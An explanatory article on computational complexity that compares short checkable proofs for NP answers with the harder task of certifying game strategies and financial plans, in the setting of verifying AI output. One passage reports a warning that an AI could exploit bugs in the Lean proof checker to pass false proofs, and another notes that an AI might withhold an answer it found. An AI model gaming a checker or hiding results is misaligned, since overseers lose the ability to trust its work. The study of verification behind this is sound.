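# Why short proofs can check NP-type answers but not, in general, game strategies or financial plans

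## What a short checkable proof is

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Part of the theory deals with checking solutions that someone else has found. Checking often takes far less work than finding, and complexity theorists have worked out when a person or program with little computing power can confirm an answer from a much more powerful source without trusting that source.

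AI has made this a practical matter. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 70-page paper that named one of its Claude models as author and claimed to prove a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, no human mathematician had checked the proof. Anthropic also supplied a version in Lean, a computer language for mathematical proofs. The Lean program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so someone who distrusts Claude can run that check without following the algebra. A plan for investing a pension fund so that it does well however the markets behave comes with no such file, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that such plans, in general, could.

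### Finding and checking

The obvious way to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8051 is to divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, works. Someone who receives the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. They don't need to trust the sender, because the same multiplication would expose a false answer such as 81 × 99, which is 8019.

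Checking the factors of a four-digit number instead of finding them saves little work, but the saving grows with the number. Multiplying two 100-digit primes by the school method takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, whereas factoring the result by trial division could mean testing more than 10⁹⁷ primes. Faster methods exist, but the RSA encryption scheme, which protects much of the traffic on the internet, relies on the assumption that nobody can factor numbers of several hundred digits in a reasonable time.

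That assumption is unproven. The number 8051 is easy to factor once you notice that it equals 90² − 7², and hence (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and some equally neat trick may exist for large numbers. New doubts about the assumption arose in November 2026. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at one of the AI laboratories, but then cautioned his readers that these were only rumours. Google published a new factoring algorithm in the same week, which Aaronson judged important in theory but useless for breaking codes. Nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that the US government and a group of large technology companies were nevertheless urging a rapid move to post-quantum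 cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand quantum computers, for which factoring is easy.

None of this affects the check. If factoring turned out to be easy, one multiplication would still confirm the factors 83 and 97, and the recipient would just need less help finding them.

### Certificates and the class NP

In complexity theory, a powerful but untrusted prover supplies an answer and a verifier checks it. A certificate is written evidence that lets the verifier confirm a "yes" answer without trusting its source. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a Meta employee having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But a list of 300 such users is a certificate,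 because the verifier only has to look up whether each of the 44,850 pairs are friends.

The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers always have certificates of this kind. The exact definition appears in the official statement of the P versus NP problem, which Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute. A set L of inputs with the answer "yes" belongs to NP if there are a fixed number k and a checking procedure R, which runs in polynomial time, such that for every input w

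w ∈ L ⇔ there is a y with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ for which R(w, y) holds.

Here y is the certificate and the vertical bars denote length in symbols. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The double arrow stands for two guarantees. If the true answer is "yes", at least one certificate passes, and if it is "no", none does. The second guarantee, called soundness, means that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover. The definition doesn't limit how much work it takes to find y.

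The limit on the certificate's length follows from the limit on the verifier's time. A verifier that runs for p(n) steps reads at most one symbol per step, so nothing beyond the first p(n) symbols of the certificate can affect the verdict. For an input of 100 symbols, a verifier that reads a billion symbols a second would read a certificate of n² symbols in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need about forty trillion years to read one of 2ⁿ symbols.

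Polynomial length is a generous definition of "short". Cook notes that a program needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could not finish even for n = 10. He defends the convention by arguing that natural problems with polynomial algorithms tend to have usable ones, though he concedes some awkward cases.

The answer to a factoring problem is a number, but the definition requires a yes-or-no question, so Cook rephrases the problem as whether b has a divisor greater than 1 and smaller than a. For 8051, the answer is no when a is 50 and yes when a is 90. About thirteen such questions, each halving the range, are enough to find the factor 83. It is easier to determine only whether 8051 is composite, which a computer can do in polynomial time without finding its factors.

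### "No" answers and the class coNP

NP guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. If an AI system fails to name 300 people who are all friends with one another, there may be no such group, or the system may have searched poorly, or it may have found a group and withheld it. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart.

A tour of Sweden shows how much harder it can be to prove that no better answer exists than to check the answer itself. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found, on 18 March 2003, a round trip through 24,978 places with a length of 855,597 units on a mathematical map. Anyone with the data could check that the route visited every place and add up the distances, but this did not show whether a shorter route existed. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69. They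 closed the gap on 20 May 2004 by proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, after a computation that would have taken a single machine about 85 years.

Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. The usual certificate is a counterexample. Suppose the question is whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its n variables. One assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no", while proving a "yes" seems to require some account of all 2ⁿ assignments. Most theorists think that NP and coNP differ. Cook explains that this is equivalent to the conjecture that no formal proof system has polynomially short proofs for all formulas that are true under every assignment.

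Some problems, such as factoring, lie in both classes. For example, 8051 has no divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 80, and the certificate for this is again 83 × 97. The verifier checks that the product is 8051 and uses a fast test to confirm that both numbers are prime. There are no other factors to look for, because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. So a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists sometimes has a short proof. This one relies on the uniqueness of prime factorization, and nobody has found a comparable fact about tours or groups of friends.

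### Formal proofs

Mathematical proof closely fits the pattern of NP. A formal proof is a list of lines in a symbolic language. Each line either states an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules, and a program can test this by comparing symbols without interpreting them. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point to the checker for MetaMath, a library of formal mathematics. The checker is 300 lines of Python code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length. In an alphabet of 50 symbols, each additional symbol multiplies the number of candidates by 50.

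Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP question, with the proof itself as the certificate. People often count lines instead, but counting symbols is safer because a line can be any length. The size of the problem must also include n itself, not just the digits used to write it. Otherwise a question a few characters long could allow a proof of 10³⁰ symbols, which no polynomial-time verifier could read.

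In March 1956, before the class NP had a name, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how fast the best possible machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length n (translated in Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)*, 2006). If the time grew only like n or n², he thought, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, because one could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, confirmed Gödel's claim that the time must grow at least in proportion to n. This lower bound is modest, since a checker needs about that much time just to read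 the proof.

If the answer to Gödel's question is "no", the statement may still be true but have only long proofs. Buss gives a family of examples that goes back to Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák. Each is the statement that a given system of axioms contains no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. If the system is consistent, the statement is true, but every proof of it inside the system has more than nᵉ symbols, where e is a fixed positive number. When n is a gigantic number with a short expression, the statement fits on one line but its proof is too long to write out. A stronger set of axioms may shorten the proof drastically, as Gödel had claimed in 1936, but only a verifier who accepts those axioms can use the shorter proof.

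A proof that is short in this sense can also be hard to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, discusses an AI-generated proof of that conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, which a computer can process, but he expects mathematicians to need years to understand the ideas. He also warns that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a weakness, although he saw no sign that this had happened.

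A more likely failure is an error in the specification, the exact statement of what the answer must satisfy. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that if somebody encodes a theorem wrongly, Lean will verify a different theorem. The consultant John Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, describes the same problem in aircraft collision-avoidance software. The formally verified program was guaranteed to work if both aircraft flew at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, but Cook observes that nobody would need the program under those conditions.

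### The ladder of classes

Above NP lie larger classes, which theorists define by more generous limits on memory, time or the length of certificates.

| Class | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | polynomial time | Is this number composite? |
| NP | certificates of polynomial length for "yes", checkable in polynomial time | Does this network contain a group of k people who are all friends? |
| PSPACE | polynomial memory, any amount of time | Can the first player force a win in a board game that must end after polynomially many moves? |
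| EXPTIME | exponential time | Can White force a win from this position in chess on an n × n board? |
| NEXP | certificates of exponential length for "yes", checkable in exponential time | A short program describes a network of 2ⁿ points. Do three colours suffice if linked points must differ? |

Each class contains the one before it. A machine with polynomial memory can solve any NP problem by trying every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory each time. Any computation it completes takes at most exponential time, because polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible states, and a machine that returned to an earlier state would loop forever.

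Theorists have proved that P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME and that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, but they have no such proof for any of the four single steps on the ladder. In particular, nobody has shown that NP differs from PSPACE, and a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to show it. It would follow, however, from a proof that NP differs from coNP. An algorithm with polynomial memory and unlimited time can answer "no" as readily as "yes", so PSPACE is symmetric between the two answers. If NP equalled PSPACE, it would have the same symmetry and would therefore equal coNP. So if "no" answers to NP problems lack short certificates in general, "yes" answers to some PSPACE problems lack them too.

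These beliefs are strong, but they were shifting in late 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P differs from NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, that beat the exponential running time many had thought unavoidable. He raised it by a point after the proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. He thought a proof of P ≠ NP itself might follow soon. On 3 December, Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

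### From proofs to plans

In *The NP genie*, Aaronson extends the idea of a certificate to questions that aren't about formulas, which are most of the questions people would like to ask a superior intelligence. He imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Any competent person who examines the evidence will see the answer, so nobody has to trust the genie. If people ask where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 is, or where astronomers should point a radio telescope to find irrefutable signs of extraterrestrial life, the genie names a place and they look there. If it names none, that is also informative, because the genie is assumed to find any evidence that exists. We can't assume this of an actual AI system, so its failure to name a place proves little.

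Aaronson's readers soon found questions that the scheme has trouble handling. One asked for winning lottery numbers, and another asked what could serve as convincing evidence of a random process's outcome before the draw. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz objected that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as the plans that sound good to people. This difference matters little for the location of a shipwreck, because the first diver to go there will discover if it is wrong. But a plan's faults appear later, and perhaps only in circumstances that did not arise while people were examining it.

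The physicist Max Tegmark has based a programme for AI safety on the difference between finding and checking. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about AI-written software, Tegmark (2025) compared the search for a program and its proof to the search for a needle in a haystack, which is very hard even though the needle is easy to recognise. He is right that formal proofs are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method well beyond software. They hold that precise formal models can capture physical and social systems as well as digital ones, and that people could require even an inscrutable AI to attach a safety proof to each action it recommends. A checker could then validate the proof whatever the AI's intentions.

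In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Stephan Wäldchen accepts Tegmark's point for theorems but asks whether it also holds for plans. In most real plans, chance affects the outcomes of actions, and the world contains other intelligent agents, including the AI itself. The AI's model of the world may also be more accurate than the human auditor's, and it is unclear how far into the future to examine the plan. Assuming a perfectly known environment and a fixed end date removes the last two difficulties, but the problem is then that of a game, which is in PSPACE and, as far as anyone can tell, not in NP.

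Tegmark's and Wäldchen's views on checking are compatible. A verifier given a valid proof can confirm it with little computation, whoever wrote it. Wäldchen doubts that a proof of readable length exists when the claim is that a plan works against every response, and he would use a conversation between verifier and prover instead.

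## Theory on why a winning strategy has no known short proof

A chess player who claims to have mate in one can prove it by naming the move. To prove mate in three, the player has to name a first move, an answer to each reply, and a mating move after each second reply. If the defender has 30 legal replies each time, the proof contains 900 lines of play. A computer reads those in an instant, but every further move multiplies the number of lines by 30.

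### The form of a game claim

A puzzle has a solution if some sequence of moves leads to the goal, and a short sequence serves as a certificate that the solution exists. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn's survey of the complexity of games, spells out the different logical form of a claim to a winning strategy: there exists a move for one player such that, for all moves of the other, there exists another move for the first, and so on until the game ends. Logicians call "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers and write them ∃ and ∀. An NP question needs only ∃ and a coNP question only ∀, whereas a claim to a winning strategy switches between the two at every turn.

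Suppose the opponent has 10 possible replies at each of 20 turns. The record of one game has just 40 moves, 20 for each side, but it proves only that the strategy won once. The strategy tree has to cover every combination of replies, which makes 10²⁰ lines. A verifier that read a billion lines a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. The prover has already reduced the work by choosing one move at each of the first player's turns. If the first player also has 10 moves to choose from each time, the whole game has 10⁴⁰ lines.

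The tree can shrink when different orders of moves lead to the same position, because the prover can then list positions instead of lines of play. But the number of positions usually grows exponentially with the board too. Theorists need more than these counts to argue that no short proof exists, because writing out the tree is only the most obvious proof. The obvious way to prove that a number has no small divisor is to list many failed divisions, but its prime factorization proves the same thing in one line. Aviezri Fraenkel, a mathematician who has worked on the complexity of chess, rejects the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves, since nim has more at moderate sizes and still has an easy winning strategy.

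### Formulas as games

The argument starts with quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs). Each variable in a QBF is either true or false and has a quantifier at the front of the formula. For example, ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y) is true because y can always take the opposite value to x. With the quantifiers swapped, ∃y ∀x (x ≠ y) is false because no single value of y differs from both values of x.

*Size, Cost, and Capacity* (Beyersdorff, Blinkhorn and Hinde, 2017) describes how to read any QBF as a game. An ∃-player and a ∀-player set the variables in the order of the quantifiers. The ∃-player wins if the resulting formula is true; otherwise the ∀-player wins. The QBF is true exactly when the ∃-player has a winning strategy. The lecture course *Complexity Theory* (Mennicke, 2025) notes that a formula with only ∃ in front is true if some assignment satisfies it, and a formula with only ∀ is true if every assignment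 does. These are the standard NP and coNP questions about logical formulas, so QBFs include both as special cases.

A board game fits this form if the formula describes the starting position, the legal moves and the condition for winning. Wäldchen adds that a game with rewards along the way also fits, because any total above a threshold can count as a win. The claim that a plan earns at least a certain sum by a certain date, whatever the competitors do, is therefore a claim about winning a game. If the other side tosses coins instead of choosing, as in the "games against nature" that *Games and Complexity* (1998) covers, the claim is about probabilities.

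Deciding whether a QBF is true is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time program can translate any other PSPACE problem into it. The problem is in PSPACE because a program can go through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the memory. NP lies in PSPACE for the same reason.

The second half concerns a machine with polynomial memory that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Someone who claims that it gets from one memory state to another in that time could not write out the whole computation, but can name the state at the halfway point. An opponent then picks which half to doubt, and the claimant names the midpoint of that half. After 100 rounds only one step is left, which anyone can check. The statement "there is a midpoint such that for both halves there is a midpoint ..." can be written as a QBF of polynomial length. So a short game can replace an exponentially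 long computation, provided that each memory state is small enough to be a move.

### A children's game

The same translation works for games people might play. In the game of geography, players take turns naming cities. Each city must begin with the last letter of the one before, nobody may repeat a city, and the first player to get stuck loses. Generalised geography replaces the cities with any network of points and arrows. The players take turns moving a token along an arrow, and the token may not visit a point twice.

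The conversion from a QBF to such a network starts with a formula whose quantifiers alternate, beginning and ending with ∃. The quantifiers are followed by a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false". Each variable becomes a diamond with a top, a left side, a right side and a bottom. The player who moves from the top sets the variable, going left for true and right for false. The next two moves, to the bottom of this diamond and then to the top of the next one, are forced, and the other player then sets the next variable.

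The token goes from the last diamond to a junction with an arrow to every clause. The second player, who wants the formula to be false, moves the token to a clause. The first player then moves it to one of that clause's three conditions. If that condition is "x₁ is true", the only arrow from it leads back to the left side of the first diamond. If x₁ is true, the token has already been there, so the second player has no move and loses. If x₁ is false, the second player moves there, and the first player loses because the only arrow from there leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the token has already visited.

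The first player can therefore force a win exactly when the formula is true. A formula with 99 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of 1,997 points, on which no game lasts more than 300 moves. Demaine and Hearn credit this result to Lichtenstein and Sipser, and report similar proofs for many other games. For example, Othello on an n × n board is PSPACE-complete, and every game ends after at most n² − 4 moves because the board fills up.

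Some games are easy to solve despite alternation. If the token may travel both ways along every link, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the winner. In such a game, a win has a short proof when all the points can be divided into linked pairs. The first player wins by always moving to the partner of the point where the token stands. The partner is always free because the token had visited only complete pairs before reaching that point. The list of pairs is a certificate that the first player wins against every opponent, and the verifier can check it in about the time it takes to read it. For the network with one-way arrows, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works in every case.

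### Games without a move limit

Chess pieces can move back and forth, so a game on a large board can go through exponentially many positions before it ends. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an n × n chessboard is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can find the winner in at most exponential time, and that a polynomial-time program can translate instances of any other EXPTIME problem into chess positions. Their version has one king on each side, and the numbers of queens, rooks, bishops and pawns grow with the board.

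J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. The Go result depends on the Japanese form of the ko rule, which stops a player from immediately undoing the opponent's last capture. Demaine and Hearn write that under other forms of the rule, Go is known only to be at least as hard as any PSPACE problem and solvable with exponential memory. Checkers is in PSPACE if the rules allow only polynomially many moves between captures.

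Exponential time is enough to solve these games because a program can work backwards. It marks the positions where a player has already lost, then those from which a player can reach one of them, and so on until it has dealt with every position. The reverse direction, turning any exponential-time computation into a game, needs a different game from the one with midpoints, because a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may also fill 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells, too many for a player to list in one move. But a cell's contents after any step depend only on a few neighbouring cells one step earlier. So one player claims that a certain cell holds a certain symbol at the end, and names the earlier symbols from which this follows. The opponent challenges one of those, and they continue back to the input. The board needs only a few hundred bits to record a step number, a cell number and a symbol, but the game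 can last up to 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

Demaine and Hearn describe a family of games called Constraint Logic, in which players reverse arrows in a network while keeping enough flow into every point. These games show the separate effects of having an opponent and of allowing unlimited length, and well-known games follow the same pattern.

| | Polynomially many moves | No such limit |
|---|---|---|
| One player | NP-complete (Minesweeper) | PSPACE-complete (Rush Hour) |
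| Two players | PSPACE-complete (Othello) | EXPTIME-complete (chess) |

A problem can lack a known short certificate even when there is no opponent. In Rush Hour, a single-player puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, a list of moves proves that a solution exists, but on large boards the list may be exponentially long.

### What follows for certificates

If every won position in generalised geography had a certificate of polynomial length that a verifier could check in polynomial time, then so would every "yes" answer in PSPACE, and NP would equal PSPACE. Any number of alternating quantifiers would then reduce to a single ∃. Most theorists believe that NP and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it. It is therefore only a conjecture that winning strategies in general have no short proofs, and many individual wins, such as a mate in three in chess, do have them.

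Even a proof that NP differs from PSPACE would not rule out certificates only slightly longer than polynomial. For example, the shortest ones might have 2 to the power √n symbols. This grows faster than any polynomial, but for n = 1,000 it is about 3.3 billion symbols, which a laptop can read. A certificate of 2ⁿ symbols would have about 10³⁰¹ for the same n. Nobody has proved, for any PSPACE-complete game, that its wins need certificates that long.

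Theorists have proved that winning moves in chess on large boards are hard to find, but not that they are hard to check. EXPTIME is strictly larger than P, so no polynomial-time program can play perfectly, whatever the answer to the P versus NP question. But as far as anyone has proved, NP could equal EXPTIME. In that case, a winning move would take exponential time to find but would still come with a proof that a verifier could check quickly.

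NEXP is the lowest class in the hierarchy proven to contain problems without short certificates, because NP is provably smaller than NEXP. For example, the "yes" answers to the three-colour question about networks of 2ⁿ points cannot all have certificates of polynomial length. These results do not apply to a single board of fixed size. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so its shortest proof has a fixed length, but the theory does not determine that length.

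### Proof systems with known limits

Theorists can avoid unproven assumptions by studying individual proof systems. *Towards Uniform Certification in QBF* (2022) defines a proof system as a polynomial-time checking procedure that matches every proof with a valid theorem. NP equals PSPACE exactly when some proof system has polynomially long proofs for all true QBFs. Nobody knows how to settle this for all systems at once, but for several of them researchers have proved that certain formulas need exponentially long proofs.

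One of these systems, QU-Resolution, proves that a QBF is false, and hence that the ∀-player wins. Each line of a proof is a clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. The first rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A second rule deletes a condition on one of the ∀-player's variables if all the other variables in the clause come earlier in the order. This is safe because the ∀-player sets this variable after the others and can always make the condition fail. A proof is complete when it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

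Beyersdorff and colleagues tested this system and two others on equality formulas. The ∃-player writes n bits, the ∀-player then writes n bits, and the ∀-player's only winning strategy is to copy the first n exactly. The strategy is simple, but the proofs in all three systems are exponentially long. The cost of a formula is the number of different responses that any winning strategy must contain, which is 2ⁿ here because every string of n bits needs its own copy. The capacity of a proof limits how many responses a single line can supply. The length of the proof is at least the cost divided by the capacity.

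The capacity is 1 in QU-Resolution and in a system that reasons with linear inequalities, so for n = 100 a proof has at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰. In a third system, which reasons with polynomials, the capacity can be as large as the proof, so the lower bound falls to the square root of that number, about 10¹⁵. But in a Frege system, which resembles textbook logic, the proofs grow only in proportion to n, because one line can express the rule that each bit equals its counterpart. The exponential bound for these formulas therefore reflects how little the weaker systems can express in a line, and doesn't show that the copying strategy is hard to justify.

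The same authors also proved exponential bounds in the three systems for a class of randomly generated QBFs, with high probability, so the bounds don't depend on formulas built by hand. Ordinary logical formulas can already need exponentially long proofs in some systems, and any such formula is also a QBF without ∀. To make sure the length came from the quantifiers, the authors allowed every correct step of ordinary logic without counting it toward the proof's length. Chen (2014), in *Proof Complexity Modulo the Polynomial Hierarchy*, went further and gave the checker the answers to all questions with up to some fixed number of alternations. Even then, an extended version of QU-Resolution needed exponentially long proofs for some formulas whose number of alternations kept growing.

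Beyersdorff, Kasche and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Algebraic Proof Systems for QBF*, proved an exponential bound for the equality formulas in a system where the proof is a single algebraic identity. True counts as 1 and false as 0. The identity is a sum of terms that equals 0. Some terms vanish whenever the clauses hold. Others are multiples of 1 − 2u, where u is a variable of the ∀-player and the multiplier involves only earlier variables. The rest are squares and the number 1. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out, and it proves that the ∃-player cannot force a win. Suppose the ∃-player could, and the ∀-player set each of their variables by tossing a fair coin. The clause terms would vanish, the multiples of 1 − 2u would average zero, and the squares would be at least zero. The sum would then average at least 1, which contradicts the identity.

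These results do not cover the strongest proof systems. According to *Towards Uniform Certification in QBF*, there are no known lower bounds for Frege systems even in ordinary logic. *Feasible Interpolation for QBF Resolution Calculi* (2016) cites a theorem of Beyersdorff and Pich that a lower bound for the QBF version of Frege can come only from a lower bound for ordinary Frege or from a proof that some function needs large circuits. Both are old, hard problems, so working with QBFs doesn't make the task easier. So far, no theorem rules out short proofs of winning strategies in the language of ordinary mathematics.

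### A strategy as a short program

A strategy can be described without writing out its full tree of 10²⁰ lines. A chess engine, for example, fits on a phone and produces a move in every position. In Cram, a game in which players take turns placing dominoes on a grid, the winning strategy can fit into one sentence. If both sides of the grid have even length, the second player wins by answering each domino with its mirror image through the centre. The proof is just as short: every answer leaves the position symmetric, so whenever the first player finds a free place, the opposite place is free too.

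The prover can instead supply a program as its certificate. If the game has polynomial length and the program is fast, the verifier can easily play against it. But checking that the program wins against every sequence of replies is a coNP question. One lost game refutes the claim that it does, and the verifier, or a rival system that searches for such a game, can demonstrate the loss to anyone by replaying the moves. a billion wins wouldn't prove the claim, because if just one of the 10²⁰ lines in the earlier example beats the program, a billion random games would include that line with a probability of about one in a hundred billion.

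The program reduces the quantifiers in the claim from a new pair for each turn to only two: there is a program such that, for all replies, it wins. Claims of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, provided that the program and replies have polynomial length and the final test is fast. This class contains both NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is smaller than PSPACE.

If they are right, some won positions have no short winning program. To see why, suppose that every won position had a program of polynomial size that could force the win. Then "the first player wins" would always mean the same as "there is a short program that beats all replies", and every PSPACE problem would be in Σ₂ᵖ. In positions with no short winning program, the prover could not even write down its strategy in a reasonable amount of space, let alone prove to the verifier that it wins.

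This argument follows the pattern of the Karp–Lipton theorem, which Arora and Barak (2006) prove in *Complexity Theory*, a draft of their textbook. The theorem concerns circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that act as programs for inputs of one fixed length. It implies that if circuits of polynomial size can solve NP problems, any claim with a fixed number of alternations reduces to one with the two of Σ₂ᵖ. The proof replaces "for every u there is a v that fits" with "there is a circuit that, for every u, outputs a v that fits". In a game, u is the opponent's move and v is the reply the circuit supplies.

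In chess on large boards, a lost game may be exponentially long, too long to serve as a short counterexample. The prover can instead supply a program that labels each position as won or lost and gives the number of moves left. A position labelled "won in 50" must have a move to one that is lost in fewer than 50, and every move from a position labelled "lost in 50" must lead to one that is won in fewer than 50. If all the labels agree with their neighbours in this way, they are all correct. A single position where they disagree is a short counterexample, so the check is again a coNP question. Arora and Barak credit Albert Meyer with the corresponding theorem, that EXPTIME equals Σ₂ᵖ if circuits of polynomial size can solve all EXPTIME problems.

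Meyer's theorem implies that if P equalled NP, so that short proofs were always easy to find, no polynomial-size circuits could play perfect chess on large boards. P = NP would shrink Σ₂ᵖ to P, and by Meyer's theorem, such circuits would then place EXPTIME in P, which is impossible because EXPTIME is provably larger than P.

Nobody has proved without assumptions that such programs don't exist. Arora and Barak show by counting that almost all functions of n bits need circuits with at least 2ⁿ/(10n) gates, because there are far fewer circuits below that size than functions. For n = 100, the bound is more than 10²⁷ gates. But a winning strategy is far from a random function, because it comes from a game with short rules. For specific problems in NP, the best lower bound they reported in 2006 was 5n gates.

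In several proof systems for QBFs, a fast procedure can turn any proof into a winning strategy. As *QRAT Polynomially Simulates Merge Resolution* (2021) explains, a formula whose winning strategies are all hard to compute therefore has only long proofs in those systems. The converse is false, because the equality formulas have only exponentially long proofs in three systems even though their winning strategy, copying, is trivial to compute. A verifier who receives a strategy as a short program still needs a proof that it works, and the length of that proof depends on the proof system the prover has to use.

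### Why other agents are not enough

Some claims can be checked even when they involve other people with their own aims. A penalty shoot-out is a simple example from game theory. Suppose the kicker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right. The table gives the probability of a goal.

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 50% | 90% |
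| Kicker shoots right | 80% | 60% |

Somebody proposes that the kicker should shoot left one time in three and the goalkeeper should dive left half the time. Such rules for choosing at random are mixed strategies. They are a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. To check this, the verifier computes the chance of a goal for each direction the kicker can shoot against the goalkeeper's proposed strategy, and for each direction the goalkeeper can dive against the kicker's. All four chances are 70 per cent, so neither player can gain by changing. The verifier doesn't have to check other mixtures, because a mixture's result is an average of the results of single moves and cannot beat the best of them.

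For two players with 1,000 moves each, the same check takes about two million multiplications. A Nash equilibrium is therefore a short certificate, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in games where one player's gain is not the other's loss. In the shoot-out, where the players have opposed interests, the kicker's strategy guarantees 70 per cent against any goalkeeper. In games without opposed interests, an equilibrium shows only that no player gains by deviating alone, and a player may do badly if the others deviate.

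The table is what keeps this check cheap. There is only one round of choices, and the verifier can look up the result of every combination. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, asked in 1994 what happens when the table becomes exponentially large. In general, the optimal mixed strategy is then too long to write down. They proved that each player nevertheless has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random, with equal chances, from a short list of moves. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has c possible moves, a list of length

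k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

is enough to come within ε of the best guaranteed result. For ε = 0.1, the list needs 346 entries against 1,000 opposing moves and only 2,303 against 10²⁰.

The proof draws a list of k moves at random from the optimal strategy. Against any one reply by the opponent, the list's average result will probably be close to the optimal strategy's. By a standard bound on averages, the probability that it is worse by ε or more is at most e^(−2kε²). If the opponent has c possible replies and k is greater than (ln c)/(2ε²), this probability is less than 1/c. The expected number of replies that exploit the list is then below one, so some list exists that no reply exploits.

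Lipton and Young call these lists small witnesses to the approximate value of the game, but a small witness can still take a long time to check, because the verifier has to try the list against all c replies. This is quick if c is 1,000 but infeasible if c is 10²⁰, as it can be when a short program computes the payoffs. The theorem also treats a complete plan for the game as one move. In a game of 40 moves, each entry on the list would itself be a strategy, written out as a tree or as a program that might contain a mistake.

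Adding players has a similar effect. With 30 players and two moves each, the full table has about 32 billion entries, while the rule that generates them may fit on a page. Being able to check an equilibrium in time polynomial in the length of the table is then of little use to a verifier who has only the rule. For two opposed players, Lipton and Young showed that if a program supplies the payoffs, Σ₂ᵖ is enough to approximate the value of the game, because there is a short list of moves that does nearly as well as the optimum against every reply.

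## Theory on financial plans and other plans under uncertainty

A proof that an investment plan will succeed may have less to cover than a proof that a chess strategy wins, because the opponent in chess looks for the most damaging reply, whereas nobody sets the inflation rate to harm a particular pension fund. But the proof must also account for how the fund's own trades move the prices it trades at.

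### Chance, opponents and markets that react

If chance decides how each quarter turns out, with known odds, a plan may fail in some histories and still have the required probability of success, say 90 per cent. The proof has to show that the histories in which the plan succeeds have at least that total probability. If an opponent picks the outcomes instead, the plan has to succeed in every history the opponent can bring about.

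When a market reacts to the plan, the proof also needs a rule for the reaction. Suppose a share costs $100 and the price falls by $1 for every 1,000 shares a fund sells. Selling 20,000 shares pushes the price down to $80, so the fund gets about $90 a share on average, or $1.8 million, instead of the $2 million it would expect from past prices. A fund that knows this rule can build it into its model and work with known odds again. A fund that knows only the range of possible reactions can assume the worst one and treat the market as an opponent. If it knows neither the rule nor the range, there is no exact statement to prove.

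### A plan for thirty quarters

Suppose every quarter is either good or bad. Thirty quarters can then unfold in 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, ways. A plan that reacts to everything that has happened so far needs one instruction for the first quarter, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of about 1.07 billion instructions.

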